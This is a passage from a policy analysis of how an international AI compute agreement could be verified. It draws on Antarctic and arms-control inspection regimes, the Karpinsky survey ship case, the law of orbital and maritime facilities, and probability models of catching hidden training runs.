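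Missing declarations would do more damage in an AI regime. An Antarctic station whose operator fails to file is still visible from an aircraft, and its rough location is well known. An undeclared cluster of chips in an ordinary warehouse could go unnoticed for much longer. A missing declaration would therefore need its own consequence, such as an automatic inspection.

### The Akademik Karpinsky

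The most serious recent accusation in Antarctica came from journalists. In 2026 the South African news site Daily Maverick reported that the ship Akademik Alexander Karpinsky had surveyed the seabed off Antarctica in the 2024–25 season while broadcasting a false position on the other side of the world. The ship belongs to a subsidiary of Rosgeo, Russia's state mineral exploration company.

Russia confirmed the survey in a paper for the Hiroshima meeting on its research that season, stating that the Karpinsky had taken seismic, magnetic and gravity measurements in two areas, one between the Amundsen and Ross seas and the other in the Bellingshausen Sea. Alan Hemmings, an expert on Antarctic politics at the University of Canterbury, places the first area off Marie Byrd Land, which is in the only part of the continent that no state claims. Russia presents the work as science, and in the passages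 Daily Maverick quotes, it does not admit to a search for oil or a false position.

Ships broadcast their identity and location by radio through the Automatic Identification System, and some 4,800 of these signals put the Karpinsky at St Petersburg from May 2024 to December 2025. In December 2025 the Estonian Navy also said that, according to its surveillance data, the ship had not left Russian waters since May 2024. If the Russian paper is correct, the signals were false and the navy was mistaken, as Daily Maverick infers. The inference has some support, because an Estonian official confirmed that the ship's apparent presence in Tallinn in September 2024 was "spoofing", the deliberate faking of a position.

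The paper could be wrong instead. Its description of the work closely matches the minutes of a 2019 company meeting about an earlier voyage to the same waters. Daily Maverick treats the match as a sign that the same search for resources had continued, but an official could also have pasted an old paragraph into a new report. Copying seems less likely, given the earlier false signal. A dated satellite image of the ship off Marie Byrd Land would settle the question.

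The purpose of the voyage has to be inferred separately. The Protocol bans all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research, and oil companies and geologists can use the same seismic equipment. Daily Maverick's evidence of the purpose is the company's own writing. Since 2018 the company's expedition diaries have contained nearly twenty references to the oil, gas or mineral potential of the unclaimed sector, and staff at the 2019 meeting discussed an assessment of mineral resources as the aim of that season's work. This is good evidence that the company is interested in mineral resources, but it does not quite prove that the 2024–25 survey was illegal, because Russia maintains that such surveys are legitimate research and no one has the authority to rule otherwise.

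The ship's operator may have had other reasons to hide it. Environmentalists protested against the ship in Cape Town during the 2022–23 season. The United States imposed sanctions on it in February 2024, but these cannot explain the first suspicious signal, which dates from February 2023.

Inspectors played no part in this. They had no right to stop the ship at sea, and with a false position they would not have known where to find it. Outsiders found the contradiction by comparing tracking data with Russia's declaration of the survey, made afterwards. The treaty requires advance notice of expeditions, which should have made this comparison possible a year earlier. When Daily Maverick asked the treaty's secretariat in March 2025 why the Karpinsky had disappeared from one list of notified ships and reappeared on another, the executive secretary at the time replied that such reporting was voluntary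 and up to the states. That reply is hard to reconcile with the treaty, though it fairly describes what states do in practice.

### Does a clean record mean that inspection works?

Muntean wrote in January 2026 that the sixteen American inspections demonstrate the treaty's value as a deterrent. *Failing to learn from inspections* also credits much of the treaty's success to the freedom to inspect. Both may be right, but the count alone doesn't show that inspections deterred anyone, because the record would look the same if states had feared getting caught, had never wanted to do anything forbidden, or had done it unnoticed.

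Weak incentives to cheat may well explain why states have complied. The negotiators of the 1950s worried about ballistic missiles in Antarctica, but both superpowers soon had missiles that could reach each other from home. A secret launch site on the ice would have been expensive to supply and would have added little. Mining there has been impractical as well as illegal. States also benefit from complying, because it gives them a scientific presence and a vote on the continent's future.

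Weak detection could produce a clean record too. If a station hid something forbidden for ten years, and inspectors visited once in that time with a one-in-five chance of noticing it, the violation would escape detection 80% of the time. If five stations did this, inspectors would still have about a one-in-three chance of finding nothing at any of them. These numbers are invented, but a visit every ten years is close to the real average, and a one-in-five chance seems fair for a small team that has given notice and is looking for a well-hidden object.

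Some evidence could separate these explanations.

- First visits to neglected sites. If violations were common and merely escaped notice, teams that reached such places should sometimes find one. The Australians inspected Russia's Soyuz station for the first time in 2010, according to the Australian Antarctic Program, and four more stations for the first time in 2020, and they reported no military breach at those four. This is mildly reassuring, though the sample is tiny and most of the stations were new.
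- Repeat visits by different teams. The more often two teams disagree about the same station, the more each of them is probably missing. Jang Bogo is only one case. A host could also agree to hide a harmless object and see whether the inspectors found it.
- Government archives. Deterrence should leave traces, such as a memo in which an official proposes something forbidden and a colleague replies that inspectors would discover it. If Soviet or American files contained plenty of these, the case for inspection would be much stronger. Files that showed no interest in cheating would point to low temptation.
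- Changes in temptation. If Antarctica becomes more valuable while inspections stay about as frequent, a rise in violations would suggest that lack of interest had kept the peace before.

The last of these tests may already have begun. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, finds that China's main economic interest in the region is still marine life such as krill, but that China may turn to minerals after 2048, when the parties can request a review of the mining ban. It also describes Chinese research facilities as important to China's rivalry with the United States in space.

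The answer matters a great deal for AI, where the temptation to cheat is large from the start. If fear of inspectors kept Antarctica peaceful, a similar right of entry might also restrain AI developers. But if states had little to gain from cheating there, the precedent is almost no guide to how they would behave when a hidden training run could give them a lead over their rivals. The Karpinsky case fits both explanations, because if the ship was looking for oil, it did so where there might be something worth finding and where no inspector could come aboard.

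## Who may enter a facility in orbit, at sea or on international premises

Inspectors could not reach the Akademik Karpinsky while it stayed at sea, and the operator of an AI facility might seek similar protection. SpaceX plans to put AI chips in orbit. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) describes this as a way around the physical and regulatory limits on land.

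Whether such a move would work depends on both jurisdiction and rights of entry, which are easy to confuse. Jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules for a facility and enforce them. A right of entry allows another state's inspectors to go inside. A data centre in Texas is under American jurisdiction, but a Chinese inspector has no right to enter it unless the United States agrees.

### Orbital computing in late 2026

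There is very little AI computing in orbit so far. The startup Starcloud trained an AI model in space in December 2025, according to The Space Review's *Space race or space divide*. Google launched its first satellite with AI chips in October 2026, and Engadget's *Google signs deal with Blue Origin to send satellite data centers* (2026) reports that it can run for only 15 minutes at a time. Google's next satellites, each with about as much computing capacity as one rack, are due to fly in early 2029. In November, Sophia Space (2026) announced that its software was running on several satellites owned by another company, Kepler. So one company may already be running programs on orbiting chips that another company owns.

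SpaceX's plan, called Starmind, is far larger. In January 2026 the company applied to the FCC, the American regulator of radio and satellite communications, to launch up to one million satellites, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The FCC approved the plan in November, for orbits between 500 and about 1,000 kilometres up. A week later Nvidia announced a computing platform for the satellites, according to Wall's *The heart of Starmind* (2026).

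Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (2026), an article on a markets website, puts each satellite's computing power at 175 kilowatts on average and 250 at peak. If those figures are right, the 100-megawatt example facility would take 400 to 570 satellites.

None of them exists yet, and SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch the first. Heat is one reason for doubt, because a satellite can lose it only by radiation. A megawatt of computing needs about 13,000 square feet (0.12 hectares) of radiator, according to *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute* (Saxena, 2026), so the example facility would need about twelve hectares. *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) finds no clear proof that large orbital data centres can work. Starmind may well end up much smaller than its licence allows,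 but even a thousandth of the licensed size would be bigger than the example facility.

### Who has authority over a satellite

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prevents any state from claiming territory in space, but satellites are still subject to national law. Under Article VIII, a state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it in orbit. Article VI makes states responsible for what their private companies do in space and requires the "appropriate State Party" to authorise and continuously supervise these companies. If the United States registers the Starmind satellites, as one would expect, they will be under American law for as long as they are in orbit.

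It is unclear how closely the US government will supervise the computing. The licence terms that Live Trading News lists cover altitude, communication links and deadlines, but not what the satellites may compute. According to Tokos, the FCC licenses satellites and radio frequencies, the Federal Aviation Administration monitors launches, and other agencies have smaller roles. None of the agencies she lists is responsible for checking AI training. Congress could give one of them the job, because Article VI already obliges the United States to supervise SpaceX in some form.

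Foreign inspectors have no right to visit a satellite. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens "all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles" to other parties' representatives, but only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Its terms resemble those of the Antarctic Treaty but are weaker. Access is reciprocal, so a state that turns visitors away can presumably be turned away itself. Visitors must also give reasonable advance notice so that the two sides can consult and avoid danger or disruption, whereas the Antarctic Treaty requires no notice of a particular visit. No one has built a compute facility on the Moon, but one would be open to inspection on these terms.

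The other clauses offer little help with inspecting satellites. Parties must consider requests to watch each other's launches, on conditions agreed between the states concerned (Article X). They must also report the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable" (Article XI). A state could comply by reporting only that a satellite does computing.

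### Checking a satellite without going aboard

The best time to inspect an orbital facility is before launch, when inspectors could count the satellite's chips and record their serial numbers on the ground. Adding chips in orbit is very hard, so the count stays valid, unlike a count in a warehouse. But the operator can send up new software at any time, so the inspection would not show how the chips are used after launch.

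The number of satellites would also make inspection difficult. If SpaceX launched its first satellite on the last permitted day and still completed the constellation by its 2040 deadline, it would have to launch about 390 satellites a day, or roughly one example facility. Inspectors could check only a sample. They would also need an agreement with the launching state, since the Outer Space Treaty gives them no access to the factory.

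After launch, telescopes and radar on the ground can follow a satellite's orbit and estimate its size. The Starmind satellites would be at least 70 metres long, so they would be difficult to hide. The area of a satellite's solar panels limits the electricity it can generate, and therefore the computing it can do. Another state could also send its own satellite to take pictures from close by. As with a data centre on land, these observations show roughly how much computing a satellite could do, but very little about what it is used for.

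Ground stations are more promising because the state that hosts one can inspect it, measure its traffic or cut its connection. But large amounts of computing can produce very little traffic. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. After a training run of several weeks, an operator could download the finished model in under two hours over a link of one gigabit a second. If the data were encrypted, an inspector at the station might not notice anything unusual. Starmind's satellites would also exchange data by laser and route it through SpaceX's Starlink network, so the operator could choose which country received the data.

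Checks at ground stations are probably more useful for inference. A company that serves millions of customers from orbit has to send answers to Earth constantly, and a government could stop the service in its own country.

### Compute facilities at sea

Floating and underwater data centres are further along than orbital ones, and nearly all are close to shore. Samoa News' *AI companies look to the ocean* describes an underwater site at Shanghai that has been in full commercial operation since May 2026, a test on a floating platform near Yokohama, and a four-storey floating data centre that Keppel is building in Singapore for 2028.

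Other floating data centers are planned or proposed, from barges of 30 megawatts to concepts of 200 (Chernicoff, 2026, *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale*). Atomarine's *Offshore Power & Compute Infrastructure* promotes a barge of 75 to 100 megawatts, about the size of the example facility.

The American company Panthalassa has built Ocean 3, a 52-metre floating device meant for the open ocean that uses wave power to run the AI chips on board. It has no engine, anchor or cable to shore, and sends its results by satellite. The company hopes to put it into service in 2027, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'de geliştirilen dalga enerjisiyle çalışan yüzer veri merkezi Pasifik Okyanusu'na açılacak*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. One of the investors considers it ideal for inference. Training a large model would be much harder on separate devices linked only by satellite.

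### The law of the sea

At sea, the rules on who may enter a facility depend mainly on its distance from land. They come from the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982). The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts most of these rules as customary law.

Within 12 nautical miles of the coast, a state has much the same authority as on land, and foreign inspectors need its consent. From there out to 200 miles, a coastal state can claim an exclusive economic zone. Foreign ships may sail through it freely, but Article 60 gives the coastal state exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and any installation that serves an economic purpose, along with the exclusive right to authorise and regulate them. A compute platform moored 100 miles off Portugal would therefore be under Portuguese control, whoever owned it. Article 56 also gives the coastal state the right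 to exploit the energy of the zone's water and winds, so it would have a strong claim to regulate a device like Ocean 3 there.

The high seas begin 200 miles from the coast. A ship there is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and other states must normally leave it alone. *Law of the sea*, a guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, explains that this protects freedom of navigation and that the convention makes a few exceptions. Article 110 allows a warship to stop and board a foreign ship, without notice, on reasonable suspicion of piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting. It also allows boarding if a ship seems to have no nationality or to be hiding that it shares the warship's nationality, but it does not list forbidden AI training as a ground.

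Article 110, however, exempts boardings that "derive from powers conferred by treaty", so states could agree to let each other's inspectors board compute ships without amending the law of the sea. The agreement would bind only its members, and an operator could avoid it by registering its ship in a country that had stayed out. The parties would therefore need the countries with the big shipping registries, such as Panama and Liberia, to join. They would also have to deal with state-owned ships on non-commercial service, which a government could use for its own training runs and which have complete immunity from boarding on the high seas.

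When a ship is in port, the port state can enforce its own laws on board. National Law Review's *From Server Farms to the High Seas* says floating data centres may need to be towed back to port for repairs. An agreement among port states could require an inspection on each visit, though the operator would choose the port and the date.

The law is less clear about a facility that isn't obviously a ship. National Law Review notes that a floating data centre could resemble a vessel, an offshore installation, a floating structure or a mixture of these. The convention defines neither ships nor installations. If Ocean 3 counts as a ship, it needs a flag and its flag state governs it. If it counts as an installation, the convention allows states to build it on the high seas but has no general rule on who has jurisdiction over it there. The company's home state would no doubt claim jurisdiction,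 and for an American company that would probably be enough in practice, but a company from a country with laxer oversight might have no regulator.

An operator would be unwise to operate a facility without any state's flag. If other states treated the facility as a ship, any country's warship could board it because it had no nationality.

### The Seabed Treaty

Governments have once before agreed on checks for facilities in the ocean. The *Seabed Treaty* (1971) bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and the structures for launching or storing them, from the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast. President Nixon hoped that it would stop an arms race before it started, as the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties were meant to do, according to Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*. It does not apply to data centres, but its procedure could be a model:

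1. Any party may observe what another party is doing on the seabed, as long as it does not interfere.
2. If reasonable doubts remain, the two states consult each other.
3. If the doubts persist, the doubting state notifies the other parties, and the states concerned cooperate on further checks that they agree on, which may include an inspection.
4. If a serious question is still open, a party may take it to the UN Security Council.

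The suspected state can delay an inspection for a long time by disputing its terms, which the operator of an Antarctic station cannot lawfully do. Such delay matters less for seabed weapons, because observation alone may show that a structure is a pipeline and not a missile launcher. But observing a compute facility from outside would seldom remove doubts about it, so most cases would reach the third step and depend on the suspected state's cooperation.

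The treaty has a stricter rule for a facility whose owner nobody can identify. The state that found it must first ask the parties in the region and any others who might know. If no responsible state is identified, the state that found the facility may inspect it, and must invite the countries of the region to take part. This rule would suit AI facilities because it removes the advantage of hiding who owns a platform.

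During the negotiations, smaller countries doubted that they could check for violations. The answer, according to FAS (the Federation of American Scientists), was that they could ask another state for help. A country without deep-sea vessels had the same formal rights as the United States but needed help from a willing state to use them. Most countries would also need such help to inspect satellites and ocean platforms.

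### Premises shared by several states

If states run a facility jointly through an international organisation, its buildings are usually inviolable, so the host country's police and officials may not enter without the organisation's consent. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations gives UN premises this protection wherever they are, and also exempts UN property from search and seizure. The protection is meant to stop a host country from controlling an organisation that belongs to all its members.

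A data embassy applies the same idea to a single state's computers. Estonia keeps backup copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg under an agreement signed in 2017. Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's permission to enter the rooms that house the servers.

No member would want to place its chips and models in one of the "neutral data centers" that the UN Scientific Advisory Board has suggested if the host state could raid it during a crisis. Inviolability would bar the host's police from entering, but it would also bar everyone else's inspectors unless the members agreed otherwise.

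They could do so in the agreement that founds the facility, and this is the great advantage of starting from nothing. On national soil, inspectors ask a state to give up some control that it already has. At a joint facility, a state can demand access as a condition for contributing money or chips. The agreement would have to settle several practical points:

- Whether each member may send inspectors on its own decision, as in Antarctica, or needs the approval of a governing board.
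- How much notice inspectors must give, and which rooms and records they may see.
- Whether states outside the organisation may inspect. They may worry about what the members are doing together.
- What protects inspectors from arrest on the way in and out, since they would have to cross the host's territory.
- What happens to the chips and the data if a member leaves.

No AI facility outside any single state's authority appears to exist yet. The nearest examples are shared supercomputers such as LUMI, which the European Union and a group of European countries paid for. But LUMI is in an ordinary data centre under Finnish law.

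A government could also misuse a data embassy by placing a large AI facility in a friendly country and having the premises declared inviolable. The host could then truthfully tell other states that it could not know what went on inside. An AI agreement should probably deny this protection to any facility above a certain size, or grant it only where inspectors have a right of entry.

If an international organisation ran a joint facility in orbit, both the organisation and its member states would be responsible for complying with the Outer Space Treaty under Article VI. Jurisdiction, however, would belong to the state that registered the facility. The partners in the International Space Station registered their modules separately, so each has jurisdiction over its own. The partners in a joint compute facility could do the same, but they would still need to write down who may inspect whose part.

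### Is orbital computing in a legal vacuum?

JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a commentary by the AI governance advocate Vishal Sharma, argues that orbital servers are out of reach of audits and subpoenas. Sharma compares them to ghost ships that no regulator can board and no court can seize. He adds that several regulators privately admit that no existing inspection mechanism applies in orbit, though he does not name the regulators.

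He is right about boarding, but he undermines the larger claim by accepting that the United States keeps jurisdiction and control over a SpaceX satellite. He also misreads Article VI as putting the "Launching State" in charge of supervision. The treaty gives that duty to the "appropriate State Party", most naturally the operator's home state. The difference would matter if an American company launched from another country's spaceport, because the United States would still have to supervise it.

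A court that cannot seize a satellite can order the company's managers to switch it off, because they live on land, as do the engineers, the shareholders and most of the customers. A company's home state can also influence how its satellites are used, even though no state owns the space they orbit in. The Space Review reports that during the conflict between Iran and the United States, commercial satellite operators stopped selling images of the region because of pressure from Washington.

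The basis for this is the nationality principle, under which a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the principle might extend on land by identifying the operators of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies ran 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which the paper uses as a rough measure of computing capacity. Chinese companies ran 5% by value, probably an underestimate because information on Chinese sites is scarce.

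Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remainder brings the share within possible American reach to about 76%. This sum is crude because it mixes capacity with money and present sites with planned ones, but it suggests that a company's home state can matter more than the location of its machines.

But legal jurisdiction does not guarantee control, as Richardson and colleagues stress. The host country and the users' countries may make competing claims, and much depends on whether the company cooperates. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value in their dataset. A home state may also not want to act, especially if the facility gives it an advantage over its rivals.

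One government would therefore have full legal authority over Starmind, the case people worry about most, so "vacuum" is the wrong word. Every other government would have to trust that one. India or the European Union could ban the service from their markets or fine the company's local branch, but they could not find out which models the satellites were training. They would have much the same powers and limits with a data centre in Texas.

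Sharma proposes that the United Nations turn certain orbits into an "International Data Commons", protected from control by any one country or company. This would not open any satellite to inspectors, because Article VIII would leave each one under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. His proposal to build proof of compliance into the hardware is more relevant to inspection, if the technology can be made to work.

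### Where law is missing and where only entry is

| Place | Who has jurisdiction | Foreign inspectors' right to enter | AI facilities in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | State of registry | None | A few small tests |
| Moon | State of registry | Yes, with reasonable notice and reciprocity | None |
| Sea within 12 miles of the coast | Coastal state | None | Several |
| Installation in an economic zone | Coastal state | None | Plans |
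| Ship on the high seas | Flag state | Warships only, without notice, on narrow grounds | None known |
| Other floating platform on the high seas | Unclear | Unclear | One due in 2027 |
| International premises | Founding agreement and host's law | Whatever the founding agreement grants | None known |

The law is settled for all of these places except a floating platform that is not clearly a ship and lies outside every state's maritime zone. The owner's home state could largely fill that gap by claiming the platform. The other places mostly lack a right of entry. New rules about space or the ocean could create one, but so could other measures.

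An AI agreement could tie the duty to admit inspectors to the state instead of the facility's location. Each party would promise to admit the others' inspectors to any compute facility that is on its territory, flies its flag, appears in its space registry or belongs to a company based there. An operator that moved its chips from Texas to the Pacific would still have to let inspectors in. For satellites, the promise would have to cover the factory and the ground stations. A company could still escape inspection by moving its headquarters and registrations to a country outside the agreement, but its engineers, chip suppliers and customers would be harder to move.

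## Unannounced visits and the chance of catching a violation

A right of entry does little to catch violations if the operator can choose the day. American observers in Antarctica gave 36 hours' notice in 2020, which would let an AI operator hide a great deal. Other arms-control inspectors have given anywhere from several days' notice to none.

### How much warning inspectors give

The IAEA visits declared nuclear sites on a schedule. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), it tries to visit often enough to notice missing material before anyone could make a weapon from it. This usually means a visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. For the most sensitive kinds, the agency aims for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion from a declared site.

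That system was weak against undeclared sites, and in the early 1990s Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons at such sites. Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that lets inspectors visit more places. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021), inspectors must usually give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. The IAEA counted 141 states with a protocol in force in March 2023. An American statute reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack requires the government to pass the IAEA's notice on to the site's owner or operator as soon as possible.

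The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for suspected cheating, the challenge inspection, which one member state demands because it suspects another of a breach. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the timetable:

1. The accused state learns which site the inspectors want to see at least 12 hours before they reach its border or airport.
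2. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
3. Within 36 hours of their arrival, it must bring them to the site's perimeter.
4. Within 108 hours of their arrival, it must let them in.

With the minimum notice, the accused state can have five days before inspectors enter and a full day before anyone records what is leaving. Much of that delay is for arguing about where the perimeter runs. The limits are tighter for most plants the state has already declared, and add up to 39 hours.

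Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*). The inspectors had no right to go inside. Baker explains that they watched the fence and checked anything large enough to hold a banned missile as it left through a few agreed exits, using an X-ray scanner if necessary.

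| Regime | Who decides on a visit | Warning before entry | Where inspectors may go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Any Consultative Party | None required, 36 hours in 2020 | All areas |
| IAEA, Additional Protocol | The agency | Usually 24 hours, sometimes 2 | Nuclear sites and some other locations |
| Chemical challenge inspection | A state that suspects another | Up to 39 hours at most declared plants, up to 5 days elsewhere | The site, under managed access |
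| Votkinsk | Nobody, because monitors live there | None | The perimeter and exits |

Monitors at the gate of the example facility could enforce a limit on chips quite well, because its 70,000 chips would fill about 970 of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, too many to bring in unnoticed. But they could miss a trained model leaving, since it can be sent out over a cable, unlike a missile factory's product, which has to leave by road or rail.

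### The inspection that no state has requested

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention's inspections. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) reported that no state had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. By contrast, the OPCW had carried out more than 5,500 inspections by June 2014, according to the American Chemical Society, which describes the routine ones as cooperative events for checking declarations.

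States have had reasons to use the procedure. allAfrica's *Sudan Loses OPCW Council Seat Amid Chemical Weapons Allegations* reports that the United States concluded in April 2025 that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons, and imposed sanctions. In November 2026, The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* reported that member states had asked Sudan for clarification, a milder step under the same article of the convention. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain called on Sudan to complete a national investigation, in which the accused government would be investigating itself.

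*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in 2018 instead of launching air strikes. By 2014 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria declared. But in May 2026, more than a year after the fall of President Assad, its inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions that he had hidden from them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. Syria declared 26 sites, and more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

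A challenge inspection might have found some of this earlier, but the accuser has to name the site and explain its suspicion, which may expose a spy or reveal a satellite's abilities. If the accuser picks the wrong site out of a hundred, or the host clears the right one before the inspectors arrive, the inspectors' report will make the accused look innocent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states do not request these inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. They therefore propose an AI treaty organisation in which unusual computing activity would trigger inspections automatically.

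Inspections also face practical obstacles. A 12-hour deadline is of little use if inspectors are still waiting for a visa or permission to land. By May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 member states had not named the points of entry that inspectors should use, and 107 had provided no record of which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

The IAEA has an easier time because it can request access itself, without waiting for one government to accuse another. Antarctic observers can inspect without suspecting a violation. An AI agreement should probably follow the Antarctic model and make most visits routine or random, so that an inspection doesn't imply an accusation. It could keep challenge inspections for emergencies, but should not depend on anyone requesting them.

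### Managed access

Managed access rules let the inspected side protect secrets while inspectors still check for a violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings or rooms to see. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is not part of a violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway.

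Suppose another state suspects that the example facility, which has 20 halls, holds more chips than its operator declared. The operator covers the network equipment, whose layout is a trade secret, turns off the screens and lets the inspectors choose five halls. If the extra chips are all in one hall, the inspectors have a 25% chance of choosing it. If the chips are spread over four halls, the chance of choosing at least one of the four is 72%. The inspectors learn little beyond whether the declared count is right in the halls they see.

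These rules would work badly for a suspected training run. Logging off the computers is a reasonable precaution in a chemical plant, where the evidence is in the tanks and pipes, but in a compute facility it could remove the evidence. The convention also exempts people and their private cars from searches as they leave the site, so an employee could carry a model out on a disk. An AI agreement would therefore need its own list of what an operator may conceal and which records the operator must always show.

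### Who inspects, and who monitors from a distance

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases, and an institution's inspectors do the work in 4.9%. In multilateral treaties, an institution's inspectors do the work in 47.4% of cases.

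The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating many mutual inspections. Two states have only two inspection relationships, one in each direction. If every member inspected every other, the 29 Consultative Parties would have 812 and the OPCW's 193 members about 37,000. A neutral institution's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

Only 47.4% of the multilateral mechanisms have institutional inspectors, so Antarctica is less of an exception than it may seem. States there avoid the coordination problem by not using most of their inspection rights.

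Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other, probably because a permanent organisation can maintain equipment and analyse the data for years. The IAEA, for example, leaves cameras and seals at declared sites. States that inspect each other rely more on their own satellites and other intelligence. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with such surveillance, and all seven that ban concealment, are in bilateral treaties.

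The Centre's data show how states have designed treaties, but not which designs catch more violations. A mechanism can also exist for decades without being used, as the challenge inspection has. For AI, the figures suggest that an agreement between the United States and China could work with mutual inspection, while one with dozens of members would probably need an inspectorate.

### How often inspectors would have to come

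Suppose that inspectors arrive at random, on average r times a year, and that a violation lasts T years. Divide that time into n short slices. The chance of a visit in any one slice is about rT/n, so the chance of no visit in any of them is (1 − rT/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−rT). Hence:

chance of at least one visit = 1 − e^(−rT)

At 40% utilisation, the example facility needs 41 days, or 0.112 years, for a run of 10^26 operations. The table also shows shorter and longer runs at the same facility and utilisation.

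| Average visits a year | 4-day run (10^25) | 41-day run (10^26) | 207-day run (5 × 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (one a decade) | 0.1% | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | 1% | 11% | 43% |
| 12 | 12% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 27 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Inspections as infrequent as those in Antarctica would almost never catch the 41-day run. Even monthly visits would miss it about a quarter of the time, or half the time if the operator switched to 8-bit numbers and finished in 21 days.

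The visits have to be random in the strict sense that the date of one gives no clue about the date of the next. If a treaty promised exactly one surprise visit a year and the inspectors came in March, the operator would be safe from inspection until the next January. With inspections every 41 days, at least one would always fall within the run, and only nine a year would be needed, but the operator would know the dates and could prepare.

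A visit is useful only if the inspectors recognise the violation. If they have a one-in-five chance of doing so, the figure assumed earlier for a well-hidden object in Antarctica, yearly visits would detect the 41-day run about 2% of the time (11% × 0.2), and monthly visits 15%. This calculation assumes that the same trick would fool every team. If each visit is a fresh chance, the probability of detection is 1 − e^(−qrT), where q is the chance of recognition, and monthly visits would detect the run 24% of the time. Meeting the IAEA's 90% standard would then take about 100 visits a year, compared with 21 if inspectors never missed anything.

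Better inspectors may therefore help more than extra visits, but they would be hard to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits inspectors to seven years of service, though it has been able to rehire former inspectors since 2024.

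The cost of the visits themselves looks manageable. All the AI computing power delivered by late 2025 would fill about 210 sites like the example facility, and visiting each one 27 times a year would mean 5,670 visits. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, and Baker puts its 2022 verification budget at around $150 million, or about $50,000 per activity. At that price, the AI visits would cost about $280 million a year. This is a rough comparison, since nuclear inspections need different skills and equipment, but it fits Baker's estimate that inspecting AI data centres would cost about the same as, or less than, what states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation.

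### Why notice matters more for computing

The formula assumes that inspectors catch the operator in the act. For a building or a stock of chips, a few days' notice makes little difference. To hide 970 racks, an operator would have to disconnect them from power and cooling, load them onto trucks and find another site that could take them, all of which satellites or monitors at the gate might observe.

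A training run is far easier to hide. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training so that a broken machine does not ruin weeks of work. An operator who expects inspectors can save a copy, stop the run and start a permitted job within hours. The operator can then resume the run from the saved copy after the inspectors leave.

Announced visits would then mainly slow the operator down. If each visit forces a two-day pause and visits are monthly, the operator loses 24 days a year, and the 41-day run takes about 44 days on average. Extra notice does not lengthen the pause, because the operator can keep the chips working until shortly before the inspectors enter. The chemical convention's five days' notice is therefore only slightly less effective against a training run than the IAEA's 24 hours, while two hours might be short enough to make the operator slip up.

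Surprise is even harder at remote sites. A ship traveling at 20 knots takes 50 hours to reach a platform 1,000 nautical miles from the nearest port, so anyone who sees the inspectors leave can give the operator two days' warning.

There are two ways around the problem. Inspectors can be present all the time, as at Votkinsk, or the facility can keep records that the operator cannot alter, so that inspectors who visit in June can see what the chips did in May. If the records are reliable, inspectors can arrive after the run has ended, as long as they come before the operator can use the finished model to do harm.

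### The inspection game

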